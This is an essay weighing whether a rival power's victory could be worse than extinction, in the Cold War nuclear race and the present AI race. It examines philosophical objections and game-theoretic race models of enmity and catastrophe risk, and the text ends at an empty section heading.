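# Is a rival's victory worse than extinction? The objections from symmetry, enemy images and self-serving bias

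## What the premise claims and what the objections say

Some people hold that a rival's victory, in which a hostile power gains lasting control over the world, including their own country, would be worse than human extinction. A government that accepts this premise can run a large risk of killing everyone to stop a rival from winning, and call that risk the lesser evil. During the Cold War, the rivals were the United States and the Soviet Union, and the danger was nuclear war. Today the argument comes up chiefly about the race to build advanced AI, in which Americans usually cast China as the rival and the danger is that someone wins with a system nobody can control.

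The Cold War version of the premise was the slogan "Better dead than Red", which caught on in the United States in the late 1950s amid arguments over communism and nuclear disarmament. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) applied it to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), where they discuss AI systems that do AI research on their own, each generation designing the next. They think a government that started this process at full speed would probably lose control of it, but that governments may start it anyway. Officials who reason as the slogan's users did could "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. The paper describes the result as "global Russian roulette" if several powers take the same gamble.

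Hendrycks and colleagues warn against this reasoning. They want governments to keep the risk near three in a million, which they say was the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Ten percent, the smallest double-digit risk, is more than thirty thousand times that limit. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the passage in full in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and treat it as a description of a present danger.

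### Three readings

A four-word slogan does not specify whose death is better, or for whom. McMahan (1986) set out the possibilities in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* while arguing against nuclear deterrence.

The speaker may mean only that he or she personally would not find life under the rival worth living. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), the philosopher Anthony Kenny wrote that he would not claim the right to disbelieve such a person, but he doubted that many people felt the same. People in Warsaw already lived under the domination that people in Britain feared, and Kenny asked whether anyone could really believe that the Poles, in the worst days of martial law, wanted the West to end their suffering with a nuclear bomb.

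Even a sincere preference of this kind has no authority over anyone else. McMahan pointed out that people who would rather be dead than live under the rival's rule can still choose death, whereas annihilation overrides everyone who would rather have lived. (This assumes the regime leaves people that option, which one with total surveillance might not.) Individual courage doesn't justify collective risk either, because a soldier who dies for posterity expects that there will be one. The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1962) distinguished risking one's own life for the freedom of one's country and of posterity from risking the existence of the species for the same purposes.

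On a second reading, the premise is a judgement about one's own country, that it would be better for it to perish than to live under the enemy. This is closer to how governments think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define the case for racing as a claim about national self-interest, and they separate it from the claim that a country morally ought to race because its winning would be much better for the world. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work.) The premise is hard to accept even on this reading. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a state which loses control of a superintelligence puts itself in extreme danger along with everybody else. A patriot therefore cannot weigh the loss of foreigners against the survival of compatriots,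 and has to choose between a conquered country and one with no people in it.

The national reading also leaves out most of the world's people. Peregrine Worsthorne (1996), a conservative British journalist who had been proud to use the slogan, came to think this was its flaw. He wrote that an individual could say "give me liberty or give me death", and perhaps a nation could too, through a majority in an elected parliament. But he and his fellow "armchair Cold War warriors" had been willing to risk the whole human race, most of it neutral, for Western liberty. He asked how they could have believed anything so preposterous.

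The third kind of premise is an impartial ranking, which orders outcomes by how good they are for everyone affected, including the rival's citizens, people in neutral countries, and people not yet born. Only this kind of premise could justify risking everyone, because everyone bears the risk. A government that appeals only to its own preference or its country's interest explains why it wants to gamble, but gives a farmer in Brazil no reason to accept the risk. Even a correct impartial ranking would not be enough by itself, since whether a gamble is justified also depends on the odds and on what other policies are available.

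### How strong a claim it is

People often confuse the premise that a rival's victory would be worse than extinction with the much weaker claim that it would be very bad, which hardly anyone disputes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that describes Chinese dominance in AI as the "single greatest risk" the technology poses. Someone could agree with that description and still reject the premise, if they thought extinction would be worse but very unlikely.

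People also don't need the premise to accept a frightening risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), an earlier survey with Hendrycks as lead author, gives the example of rational actors who are 99 percent likely to lose a war and may prefer a one in ten chance of human extinction. We can score victory as 0, extinction as −1 and defeat as −*d*. If we generously assume that the gamble wins the war whenever it does not kill everyone, playing safe has an expected value of −0.99*d* and gambling has an expected value of −0.1. Gambling is therefore better when *d* exceeds about 0.101, so defeat needs to be only about a tenth as bad as extinction.

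More generally, if a policy adds *p* to the chance of extinction and takes *q* off the chance of defeat, it pays only when *d* is greater than *p* divided by *q*. The premise is the claim that *d* is greater than 1. (Race models call this quantity enmity.)

| Added chance of extinction | Reduction in chance of defeat | How bad defeat must be, as a share of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 99 points | more than about 0.1 |
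| 50 points | 99 points | more than about 0.5 |
| 10 points | 10 points | more than 1 |
| 20 points | 10 points | more than 2 |

So the premise matters most in the lower rows, where a race adds at least as much danger as it removes. A race can easily fall in those rows, because racing rarely turns certain defeat into certain victory. The officials whom Hendrycks and colleagues describe fear only "lagging behind". A country that lags may not lose, and even if it does, the winner may not rule the world permanently.

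Some writers on AI attribute the full premise to governments. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a contest in which states race even when catastrophe is probable, because they view defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. Others doubt that governments hold the premise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a model that treats disempowerment by a rival as exactly as bad as nuclear war or disempowerment by AI, but lists this among the model's main limitations because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines. Someone who holds the premise should prefer certain extinction to certain defeat, and Arendt suspected that few of the slogan's users would. She wrote that they actually thought the losses might not be as great as some expected and that civilization would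 survive.

Those who would pass usually appeal to permanence. A lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime, that nobody can change or overthrow any longer. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime", but the idea predates the technology. Worsthorne recalled Jeane Kirkpatrick, then a foreign policy adviser to President Reagan, arguing over lunch at the American embassy in London that the Soviet Union had perfected the techniques for making its rule absolute and final. He took her to imply that the human spirit might recover from a nuclear war after centuries, but would never recover from a Soviet victory.

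The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. One bad forecast does not settle what a regime with superhuman surveillance could do, but the argument has another weakness: it compares tyranny with a war that leaves survivors. Extinction is a lock-in too. Permanence makes a bad future longer, but it can make that future worse than no future only if the lives in it are, on balance, worse than no lives. On the impartial reading, the believer therefore has to show that lives would be that bad across the whole population, including the winning power's loyal citizens. Philosophers argued both sides of this question during the Cold War.

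### The three objections

According to the symmetry objection, each side can sincerely hold the premise about the other, so holding it cannot by itself justify risking everyone's lives. *I'd Rather Be…*, a reflection on American bumper stickers of the 1950s and 1960s, says that by stockpiling bombs, Americans may in effect have chosen the death of everyone on earth over communist rule, and that "the reds apparently have made the same decision" about them. If sincere belief justified the risk, it would do so for both sides, and two powers that each ran an independent 10 percent risk of killing everyone would create a combined risk of 19 percent. In the game-theoretic model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a race is the only stable outcome when states fear the rival's head start more than catastrophe. The objector disputes whether the premise should guide action, but accepts that one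 side could be right about the other. When each side also believes that its own victory would be good for the world, at least one of them is wrong, and their sincerity doesn't show which.

The objection from enemy images is that the premise depends on estimates of how cruel a rival's rule would be and how long it would last, and an enemy image makes these estimates inaccurate by raising both. An enemy image is a fixed picture of a rival as hostile, united and immoral, through which people interpret new evidence. A concession looks like a trick, and a new weapon seems to confirm what they already believed. Worsthorne credits the American strategist Louis Halle with the observation that statesmen in the nuclear age had above all to avoid the myth of two human species, the good and the wicked, since the good cannot make deals with the wicked. McMahan added a reason to expect such images wherever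 people threaten each other with annihilation, which is that they may find it psychologically necessary to hate the people they threaten. His example was Reagan's description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire". If he is right, the contest partly produces the hatred that people then give as a reason for continuing it.

Those who press the convenience objection say that people accept the premise because it permits a policy they already favour or profit from. McMahan recalls Senator Vandenberg advising President Truman to "scare the hell out of the country" to win support for arms programmes. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying in the present race comes from the technology industry. They think that some who promote the story of a race with China probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat on purpose. Arendt (1963), in *On Revolution*, also found it hard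 not to suspect the slogan's defenders of bad faith, though her complaint was that they had proposed a terrible choice and then avoided facing it, not that they profited from it.

Two psychological terms cover most of what critics allege about people who sincerely believe the premise, as opposed to those who exaggerate deliberately. Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge facts and fairness in ways that favour oneself or one's group, usually without noticing. Babcock and Loewenstein, in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), traced it to selective evaluation of information, and found it both in experiments and in pay negotiations between Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), concluded that people tend to reach the conclusions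 they want, but only as far as they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. Such justifications are easy to construct against a hostile dictatorship, because its crimes are real and nobody can test what would happen if it won.

A biased belief may still be true. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a motive to recommend surgery, but some patients do need it. Proof of the motive is a reason to check the scan instead of taking the surgeon's word. Similarly, evidence of bias weakens the testimony of people who say that the rival's victory would be worse than extinction, but it is not evidence about the rival. Rendall and colleagues are suspicious of those who promote the race, yet they say it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could enable lasting totalitarian rule. Even after Worsthorne gave up the slogan, he thought the West had been more than justified in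 resisting communism.

Critics of the premise also have wishes that could bias them. McMahan, himself a critic of nuclear weapons, remarked that people's views about the weapons tend to depend on which dangers they fear most, and that opponents of the weapons often played down the Soviet threat. Arendt thought people who said "better red than dead" were privately telling themselves that slavery would not be so bad.

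## Philosophical argument: what follows if both sides believe it

Set out in steps, the symmetry objection runs as follows:

1. Each side can sincerely believe that the other's victory would be worse than human extinction.
2. If sincere belief gives one side the right to risk everyone's lives, it gives the other side the same right.
3. The two sides cannot both have that right.
4. So sincere belief does not give it to either of them.

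Step 1 requires only that a Soviet official could have believed the premise about America without lying or being confused. Evidence that real rivals have held mirrored beliefs would make the argument more urgent but is not necessary.

Step 2 holds because sincerity is the same whoever has it. In discussing nuclear deterrence, McMahan similarly observed that most arguments for keeping an arsenal rely on nothing unique to one country, so other countries can use them too. He added that his own argument for giving up the weapons also applied to the Soviet Union. A believer will probably answer that his side's right to gamble comes from the truth about the rival, not from sincerity. He may be right, but by answering this way he accepts step 4.

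Step 3 is the easiest to dispute. Both boxers in a match have a right to try to knock the other out, but they have agreed to be hit. Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a common ruler, which states also lack, each had a right to do whatever they judged necessary to survive, even when their rights clashed. But a Hobbesian right is only a freedom to act, and nobody else has a duty to put up with the result. A state that claims such a right to gamble must grant that everyone it endangers has an equal right to stop it.

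I think the argument works, but it only removes one bad justification for the gamble. There may still be a better one, such as good evidence that the rival's victory would be worse than extinction.

### Sincerity, evidence and merit

The statement that "both sides believe it" can suggest symmetry of sincerity (both mean what they say), of evidence (they have comparable grounds for it), or of merit (they are equally right). A writer who has shown only that both sides are sincere can easily go on to write as if their causes were equally good.

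Sincere people can have very unequal evidence. David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, imagines meeting a man in an aluminium-foil hat who thinks that nearly everyone is deluded. The man sincerely believes that Elvis appeared in his morning waffle and told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. In a less extreme case, a Soviet citizen who had read only censored newspapers might have feared American rule as much as Worsthorne feared Soviet rule, but with worse information about both countries.

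People with the same evidence can also reach conclusions that are not equally justified, because one of them may misread it. Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes two people who study the same evidence for a hypothesis. One becomes 80 percent confident of it and the other 20 percent, when the evidence supports 20 percent. If American and Soviet analysts had shared all their archives, one group might still have drawn the better conclusion.

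A defender of the premise therefore needs a reason beyond sincerity, because a government can't tell from its own sincerity whether it is right. A mistaken government can be just as sincere. Showing that the United States and the Soviet Union were not equally bad doesn't refute the symmetry objection, because a critic doesn't have to claim that they were.

### Impartial rankings and national preferences

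People who want to gamble usually rank their own side's victory first, extinction second and the rival's victory last. A rival who reasons the same way ranks its own victory first, extinction second and the other side's victory last. Whether these rankings conflict depends on what kind of rankings they are.

If they are impartial, they contradict each other. The Americans place an American victory above extinction and the Soviets place it below, and it cannot be both better and worse for everyone affected. There are four possibilities (leaving out exact ties):

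| | Soviet victory better than extinction | Soviet victory worse than extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **American victory better than extinction** | Both sides are wrong about the other | The American ranking is correct |
| **American victory worse than extinction** | The Soviet ranking is correct | Both sides are right about the other and wrong about themselves |

At most one side has the whole ranking right, and possibly neither does. McMahan's view belongs in the top left because he thought most people would find life under either power worth living.

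People tend to overlook the bottom-right case. Someone might think that no government could hold permanent, unchallengeable power over the whole world without becoming monstrous. The premise that victory would be worse than extinction would then apply to both sides. But this would be a bad argument for racing, because even winning would be worse than extinction. Anyone who holds this view should try to prevent a permanent victory by either side, an option that the choice between "red" and "dead" leaves out.

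If the rankings are only preferences, the contradiction disappears, just as two people can both want the same house. It may be true that Americans would rather see the world end than lose, and that their rivals feel the same way, but the farmer in Brazil is no more bound by two such preferences than by one. The United States and China together have only a little over a fifth of the world's people, so even if all their citizens held the preference, which is very unlikely, almost four fifths of those at risk would belong to neither country. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), included among the moral vices the egotism that "decides all doubtful questions in its own favour". A state has this vice if it treats its own preference as settling the fate of neutral countries.

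A defender might look for a position between the two. Many moral theories allow some partiality, so that a parent may save her own child from drowning even if she could have saved two strangers instead. Perhaps a government may likewise care more about its own citizens' freedom than an impartial judge would. But permission to favour one's own child when giving help is much weaker than permission to endanger other people's children for her sake. The parent may not, for example, take the strangers' lifeboat. Racing is more like taking the lifeboat than like choosing whom to rescue, because it creates a danger for people who would not otherwise face it.

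The believer is therefore left with the impartial reading, and with a rival who holds the opposite view.

### Disagreement with a rival

Should a government become less confident when it learns that capable people on the other side have reached the opposite conclusion? Philosophers usually approach this question using the idea of an "epistemic peer", someone about as well informed as you are and as good at judging the matter.

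In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2007) argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. In his example, you and a friend watch a close horse race. You have always thought her as good a judge as you are. You think Horse A won, and she is just as sure that Horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70 percent confident that you were right, simply because the judgement was yours, then after many such disagreements you could conclude that she had made about 70 percent of the mistakes. You could then decide that you were the better judge without ever having checked a result. Elga thinks this is absurd, so he concludes that you should regard the two of you as equally likely to be right.

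The argument requires you to assess your friend without relying on the judgement in dispute, a principle Christensen calls Independence. Otherwise anyone could dismiss any critic by reasoning that the claim is true, so a critic who denies it must be unreliable. In his standard example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither should stay much more confident in their own figure than in the other's. An official breaks this principle directly by saying that Chinese analysts must be deluded because they cannot see how terrible a Chinese victory would be.

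Kelly rejects equal weight. In his example of the two readers, splitting the difference would bring both to 50 percent, although the evidence supports 20. He finds it implausible that the person who read the evidence correctly should have to move as far as the person who misread it. Christensen replies that splitting the difference is the right response to the disagreement, which is only one piece of evidence. The careless reader still has the original material, which he should have read better, so his 50 percent remains a mistake.

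On Kelly's view, a government that has read the evidence correctly should still take its rival's disagreement into account. He describes a mathematician who finds a genuine proof and shows it to her colleagues, each of whom independently declares it unsound. Kelly thinks she should become less confident even though she is right, and that even the first colleague's verdict should count for something. She has no "God's-eye point of view" from which to see who made the mistake, and bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning. Kelly and his opponents therefore disagree about how much less confident the side that is right should become.

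A modest loss of confidence can change what a government ought to do. Suppose it thinks defeat would be 1.5 times as bad as extinction if its picture of the rival is accurate, but only a fifth as bad if the picture is exaggerated. If it is 90 percent confident in the picture, defeat is on average 1.37 times as bad as extinction, and a race that adds ten percentage points to the chance of extinction and takes ten off the chance of defeat looks worthwhile. If it is 50 percent confident, the average falls to 0.85 and the race is a mistake. The threshold is about 62 percent. A government below it can still believe that its rival is cruel and worth resisting, but is too unsure that defeat would be worse than extinction to justify the race.

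All this matters only if rival states are something like peers, and mostly they are not. Elga discusses two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to get it wrong. The same is true of governments with opposed ideas about liberty, religion and history. An American official may even treat Beijing's disagreement as a sign that he is right, and a Chinese official may treat Washington's the same way.

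Christensen reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks the pressure to change your mind depends on having positive reasons, independent of the dispute, to think the other person is well informed, likely to reason well, and sincere. The wider the disagreement, the fewer such reasons remain. Rival governments keep secrets from each other and sometimes lie about what they believe, which weakens the pressure further. Compromise also raises a moral worry. Robert Simpson, in *Epistemic peerhood and the epistemology of disagreement*, observes that taking the middle ground can seem sensible in trivial disputes but "viciously acquiescent" in ethics and politics. Hardly anyone thinks Britain in 1940 should have moved halfway towards the German view of a German victory. Philosophers disagree about the equal weight view itself, and Brian Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical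 and Otherwise*, points out that anyone who follows it should therefore become less confident in it.

I would therefore not base the symmetry objection on the claim that Washington and Beijing, or Washington and Moscow, are epistemic peers. There are better reasons for doubt, which don't depend on the rival government's judgement.

Both sides may be equally ignorant. In *Persistent disagreement*, an essay in the magazine Seminar, two people who know almost nothing about economics argue over whether Liberia's use of American currency weakens the dollar. They are peers, but both should suspend belief because they know so little. Holding firm in a disagreement is reasonable only above some threshold of competence. Nobody has ever observed a permanent world regime, so it is doubtful that anyone meets that threshold when forecasting what centuries of life under one would be like.

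Bias is another reason for a government to doubt its own estimate. *More hope for conciliationism* treats learning about a common cognitive bias, like learning that a peer disagrees, as evidence that one's own reasoning may have gone wrong. If people in rivalries generally exaggerate how evil their enemies are, a government has this reason for doubt even if it regards the enemy's opinions as worthless. The views of neutral observers also deserve more weight than the rival's, since neutral observers can share many of the government's values without sharing its stake in winning. People who live under the regime know things that foreigners do not about the narrower question of whether life there is worth living, although they may not be free to say them.

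### Wars that both sides believe just

Theologians wrote about sincere enemies long before philosophers wrote about epistemic peers. Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican at Salamanca, discussed them in two lectures of 1539 about the Spanish conquest of the Americas, *On the Indians Lately Discovered* and a sequel on the law of war. He denied that a prince's belief in his cause is always enough to make his war just. Princes, he said, seldom fight in bad faith and "nearly always think theirs is a just cause". He argued that if belief were enough, a great many wars would be just on both sides, all the combatants would be innocent, and nobody could lawfully kill them. Even Turks and Saracens could then wage just wars against Christians, since they thought they were serving God, a conclusion he plainly expected his audience to find absurd.

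Vitoria did allow that a war could be just on both sides in a weaker sense. One side is in the right, while the other acts from "invincible ignorance", an error it could not have corrected by taking proper care. The mistaken side acts wrongly but without blame. In his example, the French held Burgundy in the honest but false belief that it was theirs, while the emperor's right to it was certain. Vitoria was a subject of that emperor, Charles V, so his example attributed the error to his own ruler's rival.

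Another of his cases is closer to an arms race. The native people of the Americas, he said, might see armed strangers much more powerful than themselves and attack them out of fear, whatever the strangers said to reassure them. They would be innocent, because the fear was reasonable. The Spaniards could defend themselves, doing as little damage as possible, but could not go on to plunder the natives or seize their cities. (Vitoria was no anti-imperialist. He called the natives "dull and stupid", and he permitted conquest if they stayed hostile after the Spaniards had done everything possible to show that they came in peace, which in practice the Spaniards would judge for themselves.)

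The distinction between a justification and an excuse also applies to the premise that a rival's victory would be worse than extinction. A government that reaches this conclusion honestly and carefully, and is wrong, may deserve no blame for racing. But people in neutral countries would still be facing death because of its mistake, and its good faith would not oblige them to accept it.

Vitoria also set strict conditions on this excuse. A prince had to examine his cause with great care, listen to those who opposed the war, and consult people who spoke freely and "without anger or bitterness or greed". He could not decide alone or with a few advisers, because a king is quite likely to be mistaken and his mistake would ruin many people. It is hard to see how a handful of officials or executives could meet these conditions if they decided in secret to accept a double-digit risk of extinction.

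He set stricter rules for doubtful cases, because princes have no superior and judge their own cases. While a title remained in doubt, a prince could not use force to eject whoever lawfully held the territory. Otherwise one side would seize it, the other would claim it back, and the result would be "war without end". If nobody lawfully held it and one claimant offered to divide it, the other had to accept, even if he was strong enough to take everything. Nobody holds title to the long-term future, so the nearest equivalent would be a duty to accept a fair offer to share it. The analogy is loose, because two kings can see where a border runs, but a state may not be able to tell whether its rival is secretly building a more powerful AI system.

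Vitoria's rule of proportion cannot refute the belief that a rival's victory is worse than extinction. Under this rule, a prince must give up even a rightful claim if enforcing it would cause greater evils. The king of France, for instance, should not retake Milan if the war would bring terrible suffering on both France and Milan. But someone who holds the belief can accept the rule and still say that extinction is the smaller evil, because the belief is itself a claim about proportion.

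Vitoria's protection of the innocent is harder to avoid. He forbade killing them deliberately, and allowed a commander to kill them knowingly but incidentally, as when cannon fire hits a besieged town, only if there was no other way to carry on a just war and the harm did not exceed the good. He also considered whether Christian soldiers could kill Saracen children who would probably grow up to fight Christians, and answered that it is "intolerable that any one should be killed for a future fault". *Justice, Peace and Dominicans 1216–1999* credits him with first fully integrating the immunity of non-combatants into just war theory, and describes how this principle became central to the argument over atomic weapons after Hiroshima. A race that risks extinction endangers every child in the rival country, and everywhere else, because of what one government might do later. His absolute ban does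 not apply, since the race is not a deliberate massacre, but it passes his test for incidental killing only if there is no other way to resist that government.

According to Peter Vysny (2025), Vitoria's rules for fighting mainly governed the just side, giving it superiority over the unjust side but also limiting the force it could use. The modern law of war binds both sides equally, whoever has the better cause. A soldier may not shoot prisoners, even if his country is the victim of aggression. A practical reason for this is that if the law released the side with the just cause from its restrictions, both armies would consider themselves released. Drafters of such rules have to assume that some readers will be wrong about their cause without knowing it.

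### A rule that the mistaken will also use

The most defensible version of the symmetry objection applies this reasoning to the gamble. Suppose a rule allowed a state to risk everyone's lives if it judged, after careful thought, that its rival's victory would be worse than extinction. States that judge wrongly could use this rule as well as states that judge correctly. Restricting the rule to states that judge correctly wouldn't help, because every state that makes this judgement believes it is correct, so the same states would act on either rule.

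This version does not require the rivals to be peers, have equally good evidence or be equally good. Suppose the Americans are entirely right and the other side entirely wrong. If each side's gamble carries an independent 10 percent risk, the rival's gamble still adds nine percentage points to the danger the Americans face. The rival's racing also reduces the advantage the Americans hoped to gain by racing. So even the side that is right has a reason to want a rule that forbids both from gambling, provided the rule would actually restrain the rival.

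One reply is that all judgement is fallible and people still have to act. Governments raise taxes and fight ordinary wars on judgements that may be wrong. In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill attributes this reply to his opponents, who argue that an objection that applies equally to every action is not a good reason to avoid any particular one. Mill's answer was that we may act on an opinion so long as others remain free to contradict it and prove it false. Extinction removes everyone who could do that. The believer can fairly respond that a permanent totalitarian regime would silence them too. Mill's answer therefore does not show which outcome is worse, but it does show why risking extinction needs much stronger grounds than raising a tax.

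A more serious reply is that a government chooses its own policy, not a rule for every country. If the rival will race whatever Washington does, Washington's restraint will not stop it. This is partly right, and it limits the objection. But one country's reasoning does influence others. McMahan argued that nuclear deterrence encourages proliferation, both by advertising the value of the weapons and by frightening countries that lack them. China built its arsenal out of fear of the United States and the Soviet Union, India built its own partly out of fear of China's, and fear of India's spurred on Pakistan.

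A government that is sure of its evidence could accept a stricter standard, under which it may take the risk only if neutral countries have examined the evidence and agreed. The decision would then rest with people who have no victory to gain, and who would have little reason to agree unless the rival's rule were likely to be as bad as the government believes.

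## What race models show when both sides hold the premise

A government has to guess what its rival will do when it chooses its own policy. Game theorists model such choices by assigning a number to how much each side values each outcome. They then work out each side's best reply to anything the other might do, and look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. Such a model can show how two governments would act if both believed that a rival's victory would be worse than extinction, and how differently they would act if they believed something milder. It can't establish whether the belief is true, because the modeller has to supply the numbers.

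### Enmity as a number

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a measure of how much racers dread each other's success. A journal published it in 2016, and several later models start from the paper. In its model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

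A team values its own win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Enmity makes the race dangerous because it limits how careful the leader can be without being overtaken. Suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The second team can overtake only by keeping its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's. If enmity is 0.4, the second team won't find this worthwhile as long as the leader's safety is 0.5 or less. If enmity is 1, the second team will accept more risk, and the leader has to lower its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent, although neither team's capability has changed.

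Armstrong and colleagues, who introduced the term "enmity", found that lowering it always reduced the risk. They considered only values from 0 to 1, and said that higher ones, for teams that "hate each other so much that an AI-disaster is preferable", were beyond the scope of the paper. Their finding therefore doesn't cover teams that hold the premise.

The formula can also be applied to enmities above 1, however. In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, and capability varying as widely as safety, the chance of disaster is zero at an enmity of 0.5 and 50 percent at 1. Putting 2 into the same formula gives 75 percent. Most of that risk is therefore already present at an enmity of 1, before either team holds the premise.

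Enmity also depends on what the winner would do with its victory. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge to give part of the winner's profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the loser considers this spending 40 percent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 effectively falls to about 0.63. If both racers trusted the pledge, they would then take fewer risks, even though they disliked each other as much as before.

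### Racing or pausing

Governments do not usually debate a sliding scale of safety. They debate whether to race or pause, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models that choice for two states. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap is the lead that the stronger state has over the weaker one.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
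- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is the extent to which luck, as opposed to capability, decides the race.

In the paper's model, a state that pauses is slower but safe, while a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The paper bases this figure on surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast of extinction in these surveys is often around 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. The 15 percent includes disasters short of extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control, so a comparison of a rival's victory with extinction alone calls for a lower number.

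The model has four possible results. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, whatever the other does. In "Trust" each will pause if it expects the other to, and race otherwise. In "Subversion" the leader pauses because it would probably win anyway, while the weaker state races to catch up. In "Preemption" both race, which happens most easily when they are nearly level.

The premise cannot be expressed in this model. Winning is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and catastrophe is worth −*C*. Since *W* is at most 1 and *C* is at least 0, a safe defeat is never worth less than a catastrophe. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, enmity is *W* divided by 1 + *C*, which cannot exceed 1.

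Yet the states still race. The paper describes Preemption as a world in which they fear the rival's advantage more than catastrophe, but in its equations a much weaker fear is enough to make them race. If two evenly matched states face a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. This corresponds to an enmity of about 0.39, so both states can race even if each thinks defeat is less than half as bad as catastrophe.

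### A worked example

A simpler model can include the premise. Its numbers are illustrative, though they are close to those in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where a lone racer that starts level with its rival wins about 82 percent of the time.

A state's own victory is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the rival's victory is worth *v*. Enmity is 1 − *v*, so the premise is true for any state whose *v* is below 0. If both states race or both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance is 80 percent. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that paused wins safely.

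| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.5 + 0.5*v* | 0.2 + 0.68*v* |
| **State races** | 0.68 + 0.2*v* | 0.425 + 0.425*v* |

The 0.68 for a lone racer is its 80 percent chance of winning multiplied by its 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The 0.2*v* term accounts for the 20 percent chance that the pausing rival wins.

Comparing the two entries in each column gives the best reply. Racing is better against a pausing rival when *v* is below 0.6, and better against a racing rival when *v* is below about 0.88. If both states have the same enmity, there are four cases:

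| Enmity | What the states do | What they would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.12 | Both pause | A mutual pause |
| About 0.12 to 0.4 | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race | A mutual pause |
| 0.4 to 2 | Both race | A mutual pause |
| Above 2 | Both race | A mutual race |

The second row is a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the real race to superintelligence this way, and adds that the race would also endanger liberal democracy at home. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds something similar for companies. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. The third row is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would be better off if both paused, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so they need an enforceable agreement.

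The premise begins at an enmity of 1, in the middle of the third row, and states' behavior doesn't change at that point. At a 15 percent risk, a state that thinks defeat is half as bad as catastrophe behaves exactly like one that thinks it is one and a half times as bad. Racing can therefore be individually rational for states that reject the premise, and persuading both governments to lower their enmity from 1.5 to 0.5 would not stop the race.

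*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of competitors, competition alone leads the companies to race, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

The premise mainly changes how much risk a state will accept. When its rival pauses, a state that races cuts its chance of defeat by 30 points, from 50 to 20 percent. If *r* is the chance that its own victory causes a catastrophe, racing adds 0.8*r* to the overall danger. Racing is worthwhile as long as 0.8*r* is less than 0.3 times enmity, so the highest acceptable *r* is 37.5 percent of enmity. That is 15 percent at an enmity of 0.4, 37.5 percent at 1 and 75 percent at 2. At about 2.7 it reaches 100 percent, which means the state would race even if its own victory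 were certain to cause a catastrophe, just to make the rival's victory less likely.

An enmity above 2 also removes the common interest in a pause. The rival's victory is then worth less than −1, so an even contest between winning and losing is, on average, worse than catastrophe. The 15 percent risk of catastrophe makes the race more attractive to both states, because a catastrophe would prevent the rival's victory that each dreads more. Both governments would therefore reject a safer contest, and diplomats would have to offer an arrangement in which neither side loses.

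### The cost of overstating enmity

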